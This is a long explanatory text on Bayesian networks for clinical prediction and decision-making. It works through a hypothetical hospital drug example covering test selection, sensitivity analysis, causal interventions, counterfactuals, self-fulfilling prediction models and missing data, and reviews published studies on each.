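| What the doctor finds out | Risk of death if yes | Risk of death if no | Average change | Expected fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient severely ill? | 34.0% | 4.8% | 9.3 points | 0.082 bits |
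| Is the lab result high? | 20.3% | 5.7% | 6.5 points | 0.034 bits |
| Is the patient on the drug? | 21.0% | 7.4% | 5.0 points | 0.023 bits |

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 for a certain prediction and, for a yes/no outcome, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) warns that entropy can undervalue a good test. If a test raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 60%, entropy rises, which counts as a loss of information. The paper recommends using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which measures how far the probabilities move. With exact inference, the average reduction in entropy over all possible results equals the average divergence, so the two measures rank tests identically. They can disagree when the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of samples, as they are in the paper.

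The value of a test also depends on the decision. Suppose again that the hospital sends patients to intensive care if their risk exceeds 15%, and that the benefits and harms of intensive care balance at that risk. The value of changing a decision is then proportional to the distance between the patient's risk and 15%. The lab result would change the decision for 34% of patients but raise their risk to only 5.3 points above the threshold, so the lab test scores 0.34 × 5.3 = 1.8. An assessment of severity would change the decision for only 20%, but a finding of severe illness raises the risk to 19 points above the threshold, so the assessment scores 0.20 × 19 = 3.8.

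Looking one test ahead can miss useful combinations. If the threshold were 25%, neither the lab result nor the drug record could change the decision alone, since neither can raise the risk above 21%. Together they can, because the risk is 27.3% for the 16% of patients who have a high result and are on the drug. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that designers usually accept this weakness because checking every sequence of tests is impractical, and proposes an approximation that considers many tests together. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives efficient, optimal methods for some simple networks, such as chains, and proves that the general problem is extremely hard even in graphs without loops of any kind.

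*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) tested the one-step rule in simulated consultations. A language model interviewed a simulated patient while a network of 49 diseases, 104 symptoms and 70 risk factors updated the probability of each disease after every answer. In one version, the program always asked the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In the other, the language model chose the question after seeing the probabilities. The score was 1 if the correct diagnosis came first in the final list, 1/2 if it came second, and so on.

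With one small language model and 882 artificial patients, the average score was 0.45 without the network, 0.46 with the one-step rule and 0.55 when the language model chose the questions. Across eight such comparisons, the one-step rule scored lower than the language model's choices in six, the same in one and higher in one. Saley and colleagues attribute this to the rule looking only one step ahead. The network's overconfidence may also have contributed, because the rule calculates little gain from any question when the network is nearly certain of a diagnosis. The average squared error of the network's confidence in its top diagnosis was 0.39, whereas a constant 50% would have given 0.25. A simple correction reduced the error to 0.22. Saley and colleagues tested the two largest language models only when choosing their own questions, and these models gained almost nothing from the network.

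### Changing the numbers in the tables

A what-if query can also change one of the network's own numbers. Let p be the chance that a less ill patient has a high lab result, which is 0.2 in the table. The risk of death after a high result is then

P(death | high result) = (0.0612 + 0.0384p) / (0.18 + 0.8p)

*Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) gives the general rule that any answer is a ratio of two linear functions of a single table entry. Here, the risk falls from 34% when p is 0 to 10% when p is 1. The slope at the current value of p shows how much a small error in the entry changes the answer. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls the absolute value of this slope the sensitivity value.

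| Table entry | Current value | Change in the 20.3% risk if the entry rises by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 0.2 | +0.45 points |
| Death, severely ill, on the drug | 0.30 | +0.42 |
| Death, less ill, not on the drug | 0.05 | +0.42 |
| High result, less ill | 0.2 | −0.36 |
| Death, severely ill, not on the drug | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| Drug, severely ill | 0.8 | −0.11 |
| High result, severely ill | 0.9 | +0.08 |
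| Death, less ill, on the drug | 0.03 | +0.05 |
| Drug, less ill | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The 50% risk for severely ill patients without the drug is high, but it has little effect on this prediction because only about one in ten patients with a high result belongs to that group. The slopes are valid only for small changes to one entry at a time. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) reviews other methods, which measure the influence of a whole variable or the effect of removing an arrow.

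A large slope is not a concern if the entry is well known. *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference* (Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper, 2013) combines each entry's slope with the number of cases behind it to give error bars for any answer, using about as much computation as the answer itself. With the hospital's 1,000 records, this method puts the 20.3% risk between about 16% and 24%. About 60% of the variance comes from the risk of death for severely ill patients on the drug, so more records of those patients would narrow the error bars most. The method assumes that the arrows are right, so the error bars would not reveal a missing one.

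### Stating and checking scenarios in BayesL

Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, developed a language for writing such questions down, along with a program that answers them. A statement can ask for a probability, compare it with a threshold, or claim that two variables are independent given others. Square brackets change a table entry for that one statement, and the program adjusts the rest of the row so that it still adds up to 1. In simplified notation, a hospital user could write:

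P(death | high result) ≥ 0.15 [severe illness ↦ 0.1]

If only 10% of all patients were severely ill, patients with a high result would no longer reach the 15% threshold, because their risk would be 14.5%.

Users can easily write a statement that doesn't test what they meant, as in the paper's first example. In a small network about students, a student's intelligence and the difficulty of the course affect the grade, and the grade affects the recommendation letter. The example raises the chance that an intelligent student gets a high grade on a difficult course to 0.9, then checks whether the probability of a strong letter, given a high grade, is at least 0.7. The change can't affect the answer, because the query already fixes the grade. The program would answer correctly without warning the user that the change had no effect.

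Nicoletti and colleagues checked 63 statements on seven networks with 5 to 1,041 variables. The slowest successful check took 4 seconds on a network of 27 variables, 70 seconds on one of 441 and 152 seconds on the largest, MUNIN, which diagnoses nerve and muscle diseases. On MUNIN, finding a single probability took less than a second, while finding the most probable combination of values for two variables took 152 seconds. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) explains that a search for the most probable combination can't use every elimination order, so it may be unable to use the ones that need the least computation. When Nicoletti and colleagues asked for the most probable values of all the variables, the exact method ran out of memory.

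### Rare and impossible combinations

A network gives a prediction for a rare kind of patient as readily as for a common one. Suppose the hospital had records of only 100 patients. About four would be severely ill and not on the drug, and if two of them died, the table would give a 50% risk. With 1,000 records and 20 deaths among 40 such patients, it would also give 50%. If every risk seemed equally plausible beforehand, the 95% range is about 15% to 85% in the first case and 35% to 65% in the second. The prediction alone doesn't show this difference, so a program should show the number of cases or an error bar next to it.

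Van Allen and colleagues give a formula that shows how quickly precision falls as evidence becomes rarer. For a network with every possible arrow and m records, the variance of an answer P is about

P(1 − P) / (m × P(evidence) + 3)

With 1,000 records, an answer of 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if half of all patients match the evidence, and 22 points if only one in 500 does. Leaving out arrows can reduce the error if the independence assumptions hold.

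A count of zero causes a different problem. Suppose that none of the 80 less ill patients on the drug died, which would happen about 9% of the time if the true risk were 3%. The table entry would then be 0, and the network would assign a probability of 1 to severe illness for any patient who died on the drug, whatever the lab results. If a user entered a less ill patient who died on the drug, the program would have to divide zero by zero. BayesL's definition of conditional probability excludes such queries.

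The usual remedy is to add a few imagined patients to each row, the same way a builder combines expert opinion with records. Heckerman's formulas show that this keeps every entry above zero. With one imagined death and one imagined survivor, the risk becomes 1/82, or 1.2%. The network now gives a 98% chance that a patient who died on the drug was severely ill, compared with the true figure of 95%. It can also answer the query that failed before, but that answer depends on the imagined death.

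Some combinations really are impossible. If the hospital defines severe illness as needing a ventilator, a patient who needs one can't be less ill, and the builder should leave that entry at zero. If a query includes that combination, the program should report a contradiction instead of a probability. An exact method can do this because it calculates that the evidence has zero probability. A program that simulates patients may find no match for a combination that is merely rare, so finding none doesn't prove that the combination is impossible.

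## What-if queries about actions

A doctor who asks "what if this patient had the drug?" may be taking over a patient from a colleague and want to know what the drug on the chart suggests about the patient's risk. The doctor may instead be deciding whether to prescribe the drug and want to know what it would do. In the hospital network, prescribing the drug is a good choice even though already being on it is a sign of higher risk.

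### Finding a patient on the drug and giving it

In the hospital, 24 of every 100 patients are on the drug, and 16 of those 24 are severely ill. Conditioning on the drug gives a risk of death of 16/24 × 0.30 + 8/24 × 0.03 = 21.0%. Of the other 76 patients, only 4 are severely ill, and the risk of death among all 76 is 7.4%. Anyone who took these figures for the effect of the drug would conclude that it nearly triples the risk.

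Now suppose the doctor decides to give the drug to the next patient. Because this decision doesn't depend on the patient's condition, their chance of being severely ill is still 20%. The risk with the drug is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 8.4%, and the risk without it is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14.0%.

Setting a value by action is an intervention, written do(T = t). To calculate its effect, the program cuts the arrows into the variable, replaces the variable's table with the chosen value and leaves all the other tables alone:

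P(S, L, Y | do(T = t)) = P(S) × P(L | S) × P(Y | S, T = t)

This is the usual product with the factor P(T | S) missing. Adding up over severity and the lab result gives the risk of death, which differs from the conditional risk only in its weights:

- giving the drug: P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ P(s) × P(Y | s, t)
- finding the patient on it: P(Y | T = t) = Σ P(s | t) × P(Y | s, t)

A doctor can combine an intervention with evidence. If the lab result was high before the decision, the probability of severe illness is 0.529, and the risk with the drug is 0.529 × 0.30 + 0.471 × 0.03 = 17.3%.

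| What the doctor knows | Found on the drug | Found off the drug | Drug given | Drug withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.0% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| High lab result | 27.3% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 28.8% |
| Normal lab result | 8.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Severely ill | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Less ill | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

A doctor who misread 27.3% and 14.0% as the effects of treating and not treating a patient with a high result would withhold the drug, raising the patient's risk from 17.3% to 28.8%. Once the doctor knows the severity, the two readings give the same risks, because a colleague's prescription then adds no information about the patient.

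Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, define confounding as a difference between observing a treatment and setting it, P(Y | T = t) ≠ P(Y | do(T = t)). In their simulation, people with worse headaches take more aspirin. Those who take more have longer headaches on average, but among people with equally bad headaches, those who take more recover sooner. Higher doses would be associated with longer headaches even if aspirin had no effect.

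A randomized trial cuts the arrow physically, because a coin toss replaces the doctor's judgment in deciding who is treated. In a large enough trial at the hospital, 8.4% of the treated patients and 14.0% of the others would die, and comparing these rates would give the effect without a network.

The same method can compare policies. The program can give the drug variable a new table and new parents instead of fixing its value for everyone. For example, a rule that gives the drug to every patient with a high lab result replaces the arrow from severity to the drug with one from the lab result.

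| Who gets the drug | Share of patients treated | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 140 |
| Current practice | 24% | 106 |
| Patients with a high lab result | 34% | 101 |
| Severely ill patients only | 20% | 100 |
| Everyone | 100% | 84 |

Statisticians disagree about whether such questions need special notation. Pearl holds that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator", while Andrew Gelman finds the added causal structure an unnecessary complication. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability is enough if you write down both worlds. For the hospital, this means one network with two copies of the variables, one where doctors choose the drug and one where someone assigns it. The copies share the tables for severity and death but not the one for the drug. The answer is again 8.4%, so the dispute is mostly about convenience. The longer version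 has the advantage of making the builder write down which tables stay the same.

### What has to be true before anyone acts on the answer

Heckerman suggests that a network can help an analyst judge whether more advertising would raise sales, even if nobody has run an experiment. The same argument would let the hospital choose treatments from its records. It has four premises:

1. Every arrow points from a cause to its effect.
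2. The network leaves out no common cause of its variables.
3. The tables are right for the patients concerned.
4. The action changes its target and nothing else directly.

If all four hold, the do calculation gives the risk under each option, and the doctor can choose the lower one.

*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) points out that a causal Bayesian network looks exactly like an ordinary one, but gives correct results for interventions only if its arrows point from cause to effect. The eight equivalent hospital graphs illustrate this by giving identical predictions but three different answers about the drug.

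| Arrows at the drug | Number of graphs | Risk if given | Risk if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity → drug → death | 2 | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Drug → severity and drug → death | 2 | 21.0% | 7.4% |
| Death → drug | 4 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Doctors can identify the top row from the order of events, but that order is less obvious for pairs such as obesity and inactivity, where each can lead to the other.

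**Missing common causes.** If the hospital doesn't record severity, adjusting for the lab result instead removes only part of the bias. Comparing patients with the same lab result, then averaging over the results, gives a risk of 14.8% with the drug and 8.3% without. This halves the apparent harm, but the drug still looks dangerous. More records would make these estimates more precise without removing the remaining bias.

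The network needs only enough common causes to block every path between the drug and death that starts with an arrow into the drug. If older patients get the drug more often, but age affects death only by making severe illness more likely, the hospital can leave age out as long as it records severity.

Pruning for prediction can violate this condition without anyone noticing. It keeps or drops a variable based on how much the variable improves the predicted risk of death. A variable that strongly influences the doctors' choice of treatment may add little, because it can mostly be inferred from the treatment. Leaving it out then barely affects the AUC but biases the estimated effect of the treatment.

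A what-if question about an action often depends on the probability-table rows with the least data, because doctors tend to avoid the worse option. A one-point error in the 50% risk for severely ill patients without the drug moved the predicted risk after a high result by 0.11 points, but it moves the 28.8% risk predicted if the drug is withheld by 0.53 points. Only about 40 of the hospital's 1,000 records contribute to the row for severely ill patients without the drug. If doctors gave the drug to every severely ill patient, that row would be empty, and the question couldn't be answered from the records.

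*Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* calls an intervention "ideal" if it changes only the intended variable. Real interventions often change other things too. If the hospital gives the drug only on a ward where nurses check patients every hour, the 30% risk reflects both the drug and the nursing, so a doctor shouldn't expect the same risk when prescribing the drug for use at home. Treating everyone would also put four times as many patients on that ward, so each would get less attention.

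### A lung cancer network that nearly always chose surgery

Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care*, used a network to recommend treatments. Their data covered 117,426 English patients and 13 variables, including cancer stage, general fitness, treatment and one-year survival. Learning the arrows from data alone produced very different graphs, and the best-fitting one had arrows that ran against the order of events. They chose a graph that an algorithm had learned with the variables in time order, from patient characteristics to treatment to survival.

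They next cut the arrows into treatment. For each of 4,020 patients who had received treatment intended to cure them, the program then picked the treatment with the highest predicted survival. Its choice matched the recorded treatment for only 29% of patients, or 76% counting partial matches, such as surgery alone versus surgery followed by chemotherapy. It almost always picked a plan that included surgery, even for advanced cancers, and it never picked radiotherapy or chemotherapy alone.

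The database didn't record whether a patient could withstand an operation, which depends on things like heart function. Surgeons operate on the patients who can, and those patients would probably live longer under any treatment. The network's estimate of the benefit of surgery therefore probably includes some of the benefit of being fit enough for it. Cutting the arrows into treatment removes the influence of recorded causes, but it can't correct for unrecorded ones such as fitness.

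Sesen and colleagues attributed the mismatch mainly to factors missing from the data and the query, including fitness for surgery, quality of life and cost. A follow-up paper, *Lung Cancer Assistant* (Sesen, Peake and colleagues, 2014), compared the network with rules taken from clinical guidelines, which used general fitness and heart disease as rough substitutes for suitability for surgery. The rules matched the recorded treatment for 57% of the same patients, compared with 27% for the network. Doctors don't always choose the best treatment, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error, but a network that recommends surgery for nearly every patient is clearly missing something.

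### A check against a randomized trial

The best test of an intervention query is an experiment, but few studies have one to compare with. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It studies thrombectomy, a procedure that removes the blood clot causing a stroke. In its records of 1,803 patients from five European centers, 52.6% of those who had the procedure recovered well, compared with 60.7% of those who did not. But the treated patients had had much worse strokes, with a median severity score of 14 compared with 5.

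They drew a graph from medical knowledge, with a formula in place of each table, and fitted it to the 1,275 patients with more serious strokes. The data supported one disputed arrow, from disability before the stroke to stroke severity, because leaving it out contradicted the records. They then removed the arrows into treatment and predicted the outcomes of 500 patients in an earlier randomized trial. The predicted benefit of thrombectomy was 10.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 in the trial (95% range 5.1 to 21.9).

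The model got the direction of the effect right, while a plain comparison of all the records got it wrong. But among the 1,275 patients used for fitting, the plain difference in recovery was 8.0 points in favor of thrombectomy, which also falls within the trial's range. This test is therefore weak evidence that the graph itself improved the estimate.

The predicted recovery rates were also much further off than the predicted benefit. The model predicted that 38.3% of the trial's patients would recover well without thrombectomy and 49.1% with it, but the actual rates were 19.1% and 32.6%. Herzog and colleagues call this slightly over-optimistic, which understates the error. They suspect that the patients in the two data sets were too different.

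The evidence for the estimates of each patient's benefit is weaker still. The model's formula assumed that thrombectomy shifts everyone's odds in the same direction, so it couldn't have identified a patient whom the procedure would harm. Herzog and colleagues also found that treated patients with higher predicted chances recovered more often. That shows the model can predict who will do well after the procedure, but not how much the procedure helped, because some of those patients might have recovered without it.

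### What would have happened to a past patient

A counterfactual question is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose a severely ill patient didn't get the drug and died, and her family asks whether it would have saved her. The table for death gives a 50% risk without the drug and 30% with it, but those are the risks for severely ill patients in general, and she is one of those who died without it.

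Answering the family requires knowing how many severely ill patients belong to each of four kinds. These numbers can't be worked out from the tables, because each of the columns below fits the tables perfectly.

| Kind of severely ill patient | If the drug never kills anyone | If the two outcomes are independent | If the drug saves as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 30% | 15% | 0% |
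| Dies only without the drug | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Dies only with the drug | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Survives either way | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| **Chance that the drug would have saved her** | **40%** | **70%** | **100%** |

In the first column, 20 of every 50 patients who die without the drug would have lived with it, or 40%. A perfect randomized trial couldn't narrow the range either, because nobody can see the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how the drug works, such as that it never kills anyone.

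A structural causal model supplies such assumptions by replacing each table with a function of the variable's parents and some unobserved factors, such as how a patient's body handles the drug. The program uses what happened to update its estimate of the unobserved factors, then sets the drug variable to its other value and recalculates the outcome.

Some questions about the past are easier because they don't use the patient's outcome. For example, the hospital can ask what risk its treated patients would have faced without the drug. Two-thirds of them are severely ill, so the risk would have been 2/3 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 35.0%, compared with 21.0% on the drug. If the four premises hold, the graph and its tables are enough to calculate this.

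### Probabilistic Causal Fusion

*Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data*, first released in 2025, presents Probabilistic Causal Fusion, a framework meant to handle prediction, interventions and counterfactuals together. Five algorithms each learn a graph from the data, and the framework keeps the arrows that at least two of them find. The combined graph determines the order in which 100 probability trees split the patients, one variable at a time, and the framework averages the trees' predictions. To model an intervention, it changes the probabilities on a tree's branches so that the variable is certain to take the chosen value.

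The developers tested it on intensive care records from a Boston hospital, a long-running heart study and a US telephone survey.

| Data | Outcome | Framework's AUC | Logistic regression | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | Stay longer than 4 days | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Framingham (4,238 records) | Heart disease within 10 years | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| BRFSS 2015 (253,680 responses) | Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

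The predictions are about as good as those of ordinary models. However, each figure reported as an AUC is actually the average of two numbers, the share of affected people and the share of unaffected people that the model classified correctly. It therefore measures the accuracy of yes/no answers at a single threshold, not how well the model ranks people.

The claims about interventions have much less support. The developers set one variable at a time and compared the direction of the change with the medical literature. Setting creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to a low value raised the predicted probability of a long stay. They considered this consistent with studies linking low creatinine to muscle loss. But if muscle loss is a common cause of low creatinine and long stays, changing creatinine alone should not affect the length of stay. The match with the literature therefore suggests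 that the framework reproduced an association rather than a causal effect.

The direction of the arrows is also doubtful. In the Framingham data, the framework treats diabetes as an influence on heart disease, and in the survey, it treats heart disease as an influence on diabetes. Both could be partly true, but in each case the outcome the developers wanted to predict comes last in the order.

The developers also used chi-square tests to confirm that every variable they intervened on was associated with its outcome. These tests don't establish causation, since the hospital's drug would also be associated with death if severity were ignored. The developers acknowledge that unrecorded common causes could invalidate the results, and they leave validation against experiments to future work.

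In their example of a counterfactual, a patient with fever and low blood pressure has a 72% chance of a long stay, which drops to 51% if the program sets the temperature to normal. They suggest that earlier fever control might have shortened the stay. Yet across the intensive care data, setting a high fever to a normal temperature reduced the chance of a long stay only slightly, and setting high glucose to normal raised it. These questions are all of the easier kind, since none of them uses what happened to the patient afterward. Nobody has checked the answers, and it would be impossible to check them for a single patient.

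### When acting on an accurate prediction does harm

A hospital can also harm patients by letting an accurate prediction decide who gets treated, without asking how treatment would change the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a center that has to cut back on radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer and keeps it for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because their life expectancy is shorter, but these tumours also respond best to radiotherapy. The untreated patients then die sooner, as the model predicted, which makes the model appear more accurate than before.

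The same thing can happen in the hospital example. Suppose every patient used to get the drug, and a model predicts death from severity alone. When the drug runs short, the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis. The risk of death for severely ill patients rises from 30% to 50%, and deaths rise from 84 to 124 per 1,000 patients. The model's AUC also rises, from 0.78 to 0.85, because the gap in risk between severely ill patients and the rest has widened.

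A helpful policy can lower the model's AUC. If nobody used to get the drug, and the hospital starts giving it to patients the model flags as severely ill, deaths fall from 140 to 100 per 1,000, but the AUC also falls, from 0.80 to 0.72. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

In the harmful case, checking calibration would reveal a change, since 50% of the severely ill now die and the model still predicts 30%. But good calibration isn't reassuring, because van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, then either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes/no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

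A correct intervention query would have avoided the mistake. The drug lowers the risk by 20 percentage points for the severely ill and by 2 points for everyone else, so a hospital that runs short should give it to the severely ill first. The prediction model couldn't have revealed this on its own, because everyone in its training data got the drug. A network trained on the same records would also have had no data on untreated patients.

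Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the decisions made with a model rather than its predictions. In a cluster randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors get access to the model, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Such a trial would work equally well for a Bayesian network that recommends treatments, because it doesn't depend on the network's arrows being right.

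## Predicting and learning when values are missing

Hospital records often have missing values because staff skip tests, samples get lost and patients forget their medical history. An ordinary regression needs a number for every input, so someone has to fill in the missing values before it can make a prediction. A Bayesian network can make predictions and learn its probability tables without filling them in. The results are reliable only if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, once the recorded data are taken into account. Hospital data often don't meet this condition.

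### Summing over an unknown value

The network treats a missing value m like any other unobserved variable, averaging over its possible values according to their probabilities given the evidence e:

P(Y | e) = Σ P(Y | e, m) × P(m | e)

Suppose a patient is on the drug but has no lab result. The risk of death would be 27.3% with a high result and 8.4% with a normal one. Two-thirds of patients on the drug have a high result, so the risk is 2/3 × 27.3% + 1/3 × 8.4% = 21.0%. The network gives the same figure for patients on the drug overall, because summing over an unknown lab result has the same effect as leaving it out.

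The usual alternative is imputation, filling in the missing value with an estimate. Most patients in the hospital have a normal result, and entering "normal" would lower this patient's predicted risk to 8.4%. Imputation that takes the drug into account would enter "high", the more likely result for patients on it, and raise the prediction to 27.3%. Both figures are wrong because the model treats a guess as if it were a laboratory result.

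Small differences can also decide which value the program fills in. In a tutorial for bnlearn, a package for learning Bayesian networks, one missing variable has three possible values with probabilities of 33.3%, 33.1% and 33.6%. Imputation picks the third and discards the other two. Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing several values at random according to their probabilities and repeating the analysis with each, but it takes more computing time.

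### One network for every combination of tests

Ocular myasthenia gravis weakens the muscles around the eyes, causing drooping eyelids and double vision. It is hard to diagnose, and many clinics can't perform all the tests for it. *Multivariable Prediction Model for Suspected Ocular Myasthenia Gravis* (Handzic, Furter and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts the disease from whichever tests a clinic has. Each of its 11 predictors can be known or unknown, which gives 2,048 possible combinations.

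They fitted the network to 89 patients with suspected myasthenia at the University Hospital Zurich, 39 of whom had the disease. The published tables are small enough to work through by hand. For example, a woman starts with a 34% chance of having the disease. If she is under 50 and a blood test finds none of the antibodies typical of it, her odds are multiplied by 0.43, because 41.5% of patients with the disease in this age group test negative, compared with 95.8% of those without it. Further test results change the odds in the same way.

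| What the clinic knows about the woman | Chance of ocular myasthenia |
|---|---|
| Her sex | 34% |
| Also that she is under 50 and has no antibodies | 18% |
| Also that an ice pack improves her drooping eyelid | 31% |
| No ice test, but a positive edrophonium test | 64% |

The edrophonium test uses a drug that briefly restores muscle strength in people with the disease. A clinic that can't perform it can leave it out and still get a prediction, though a less certain one. Age and the disease both influence the antibody result, a common-effect pattern, so age affects the predicted chance of disease only once that result is known. Its effect is then large. For a woman over 70, a negative antibody test lowers the chance of disease to about 5%, because the test misses far fewer cases in older patients.

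Handzic and colleagues write that they used complete cases and imputed nothing. Their published tables match the counts of all patients who had the test in question, not only those who had every test. Of the 89 patients, 38 had no ice test and 18 had no edrophonium test, but the antibody table uses all 89 and the ice test table uses 51. The bnlearn package, which they used, fits tables this way by default. This makes better use of the data than discarding every incomplete record. In the bnlearn tutorial, only an eighth of the values in 80 records are missing, but deleting every record with a gap leaves 20.

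In cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, the network's AUC was 0.98 with the antibody and edrophonium tests together. Among 30 other Zurich patients who had both tests, it was 0.90. In a Toronto group, the AUC for the antibody test was 0.88. Handzic and colleagues call the AUCs remarkably stable, but 23 of the 24 Toronto patients had the disease, so the Toronto AUC depends on how the network ranked a single healthy person.

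The validation also didn't test the network's main selling point, that it can predict from whatever a patient's record contains. For each chosen set of tests, Handzic and colleagues included only the patients who had all of them, whereas a clinic would use the network for every patient.

### Why the value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following work by Donald Rubin in the 1970s. The names are confusing, because "missing at random" doesn't mean that values are missing purely by chance.

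| Kind | What the chance of a missing value depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | None of the patient's values | The laboratory loses one sample in ten |
| Missing at random | Only values that are on record | Doctors order the lab test more often for the severely ill, and every record includes severity |
| Missing not at random | Values that are not on record | Doctors order the test in the same way, but nobody records severity |

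The doctors behave identically in the last two rows, so whether a value is missing at random depends on what else the record contains as well as on how the gap arose. In the first two cases, a program can sum over the missing values without modelling why they are missing. Scutari calls these gaps "ignorable".

The bnlearn tutorial demonstrates the difference with 300 simulated cases of two related variables, both with a true average of 0 and a correlation of 0.5. It deletes about half the values of the second variable in each of the three ways. The average of the remaining values is −0.04 when values are missing completely at random, 0.26 when they are missing at random and 0.43 when they are missing not at random, where the correlation also drops to 0.27. When values are missing at random, the correlation is close to the truth but the average is clearly off, although the tutorial describes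 both estimates as close. An analyst could correct the average using the first variable, which is known for every case.

Selective testing also appears in the myasthenia study. In the Zurich validation group, doctors gave the edrophonium test to only 31 of 69 patients. Some of the others had a medical reason to avoid it or had already tested positive for antibodies. The test detected 72% of cases here, compared with 94% in the original group, and Handzic and colleagues think the selection probably explains the drop. But the network treats the antibody and edrophonium results as independent among patients with the disease. If they were, skipping patients with antibodies wouldn't change the detection rate. Either the assumption is wrong, perhaps because patients without antibodies have a milder disease, or the drop is partly chance, since only 18 of the tested patients had the disease.

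### A variable for "test ordered"

Suppose the hospital's doctors order the lab test for 95% of severely ill patients and 40% of the others. A patient arrives whose severity and treatment are unknown, and nobody has ordered the test. The network sums over the missing result and predicts a 10.6% risk of death, the same as for the average patient.

However, the missing test is a sign that a doctor didn't consider the patient very ill. Severely ill patients without a test make up 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of all patients, and less ill patients without one make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The probability of severe illness is therefore 0.01 / 0.49, or 2%, and the risk of death is 0.020 × 0.34 + 0.980 × 0.048 = 5.4%, about half the network's prediction.

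Patients who had the test are affected too. Severely ill patients with a high result make up 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.171 of all patients, and less ill patients with a high result make up 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.064. The probability of severe illness after a high result is therefore 0.171 / 0.235, or 73%, rather than 53%.

To correct these predictions, the builder adds a variable for whether anyone ordered the test and draws an arrow to it from severity. The new variable's table holds two numbers, 0.95 and 0.40, and the user enters "yes" or "no" for every patient.

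| Patient | Network without the new variable | Network with it (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No test ordered | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| High result | 20.3% | 26.0% |
| Normal result | 5.7% | 6.8% |

The original network also ranks patients in the wrong order, giving those with a normal result a lower risk than untested ones. The problem barely affects the AUC across all patients, which is 0.68 without the new variable and 0.70 with it.

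The new variable improves the network but ties it to one hospital's testing policy. Suppose another hospital tests everyone and adopts the network with the 0.95 and 0.40 unchanged. Because every patient there has a test, the network raises everyone's probability of severe illness. It predicts a 26.0% risk for patients with a high result, when the true risk is 20.3%. The same error occurs if the first hospital starts testing everyone, because this intervention removes the arrow from severity to the test. The builder has to update the table whenever the testing policy changes.

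### Drawing the reason for a gap

The arrow from severity to "test ordered" is a small example of a missingness graph, which Mohan and Pearl developed in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). For each variable with gaps, the graph includes its true value, an indicator of whether anyone observed it, and the recorded entry, which is either the true value or a blank. The builder then draws arrows into the indicator from whatever affects the chance of a gap.

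The hospital can use d-separation to identify which kind of missing data it has. The true lab result and the indicator are connected only through severity, their common cause, so knowing the severity blocks the path. If every record includes severity, the results are missing at random. Among severely ill patients, the tested and untested then have the same share of high results, so the hospital can estimate the 0.9 in the table from the tested group alone. Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if it can be estimated correctly despite the missing values.

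If the records don't include severity, the path stays open and the tested patients are a misleading sample. In the invented hospital, 46% of tested patients have a high result, compared with 34% of all patients. If the laboratory's machine failed to report very high values, for example, there would be an arrow directly from the true result to the indicator. This would be worse, because no other variable can block a direct arrow.

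Some quantities are recoverable even when data are missing not at random. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives an example in which some treated patients don't report their outcome and staff accidentally delete some treatment records. The gaps in the outcomes depend on treatment, which is itself sometimes missing. The solution is to estimate the two parts from different records:

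P(treatment, outcome) = P(treatment, where recorded) × P(outcome given treatment, where both are recorded)

Suppose the hospital loses a random tenth of its drug records, and staff record whether a patient died for everyone not on the drug but only half of those on it. Among patients with both entries, 9.2% died, which is below the true rate of 10.6%. The remaining drug records give the correct share of patients on the drug, 24%, and the records with both entries give the correct risks of death, 21.0% with the drug and 7.4% without it. Combining these gives the true rate, 0.24 × 21.0% + 0.76 × 7.4% = 10.6%.

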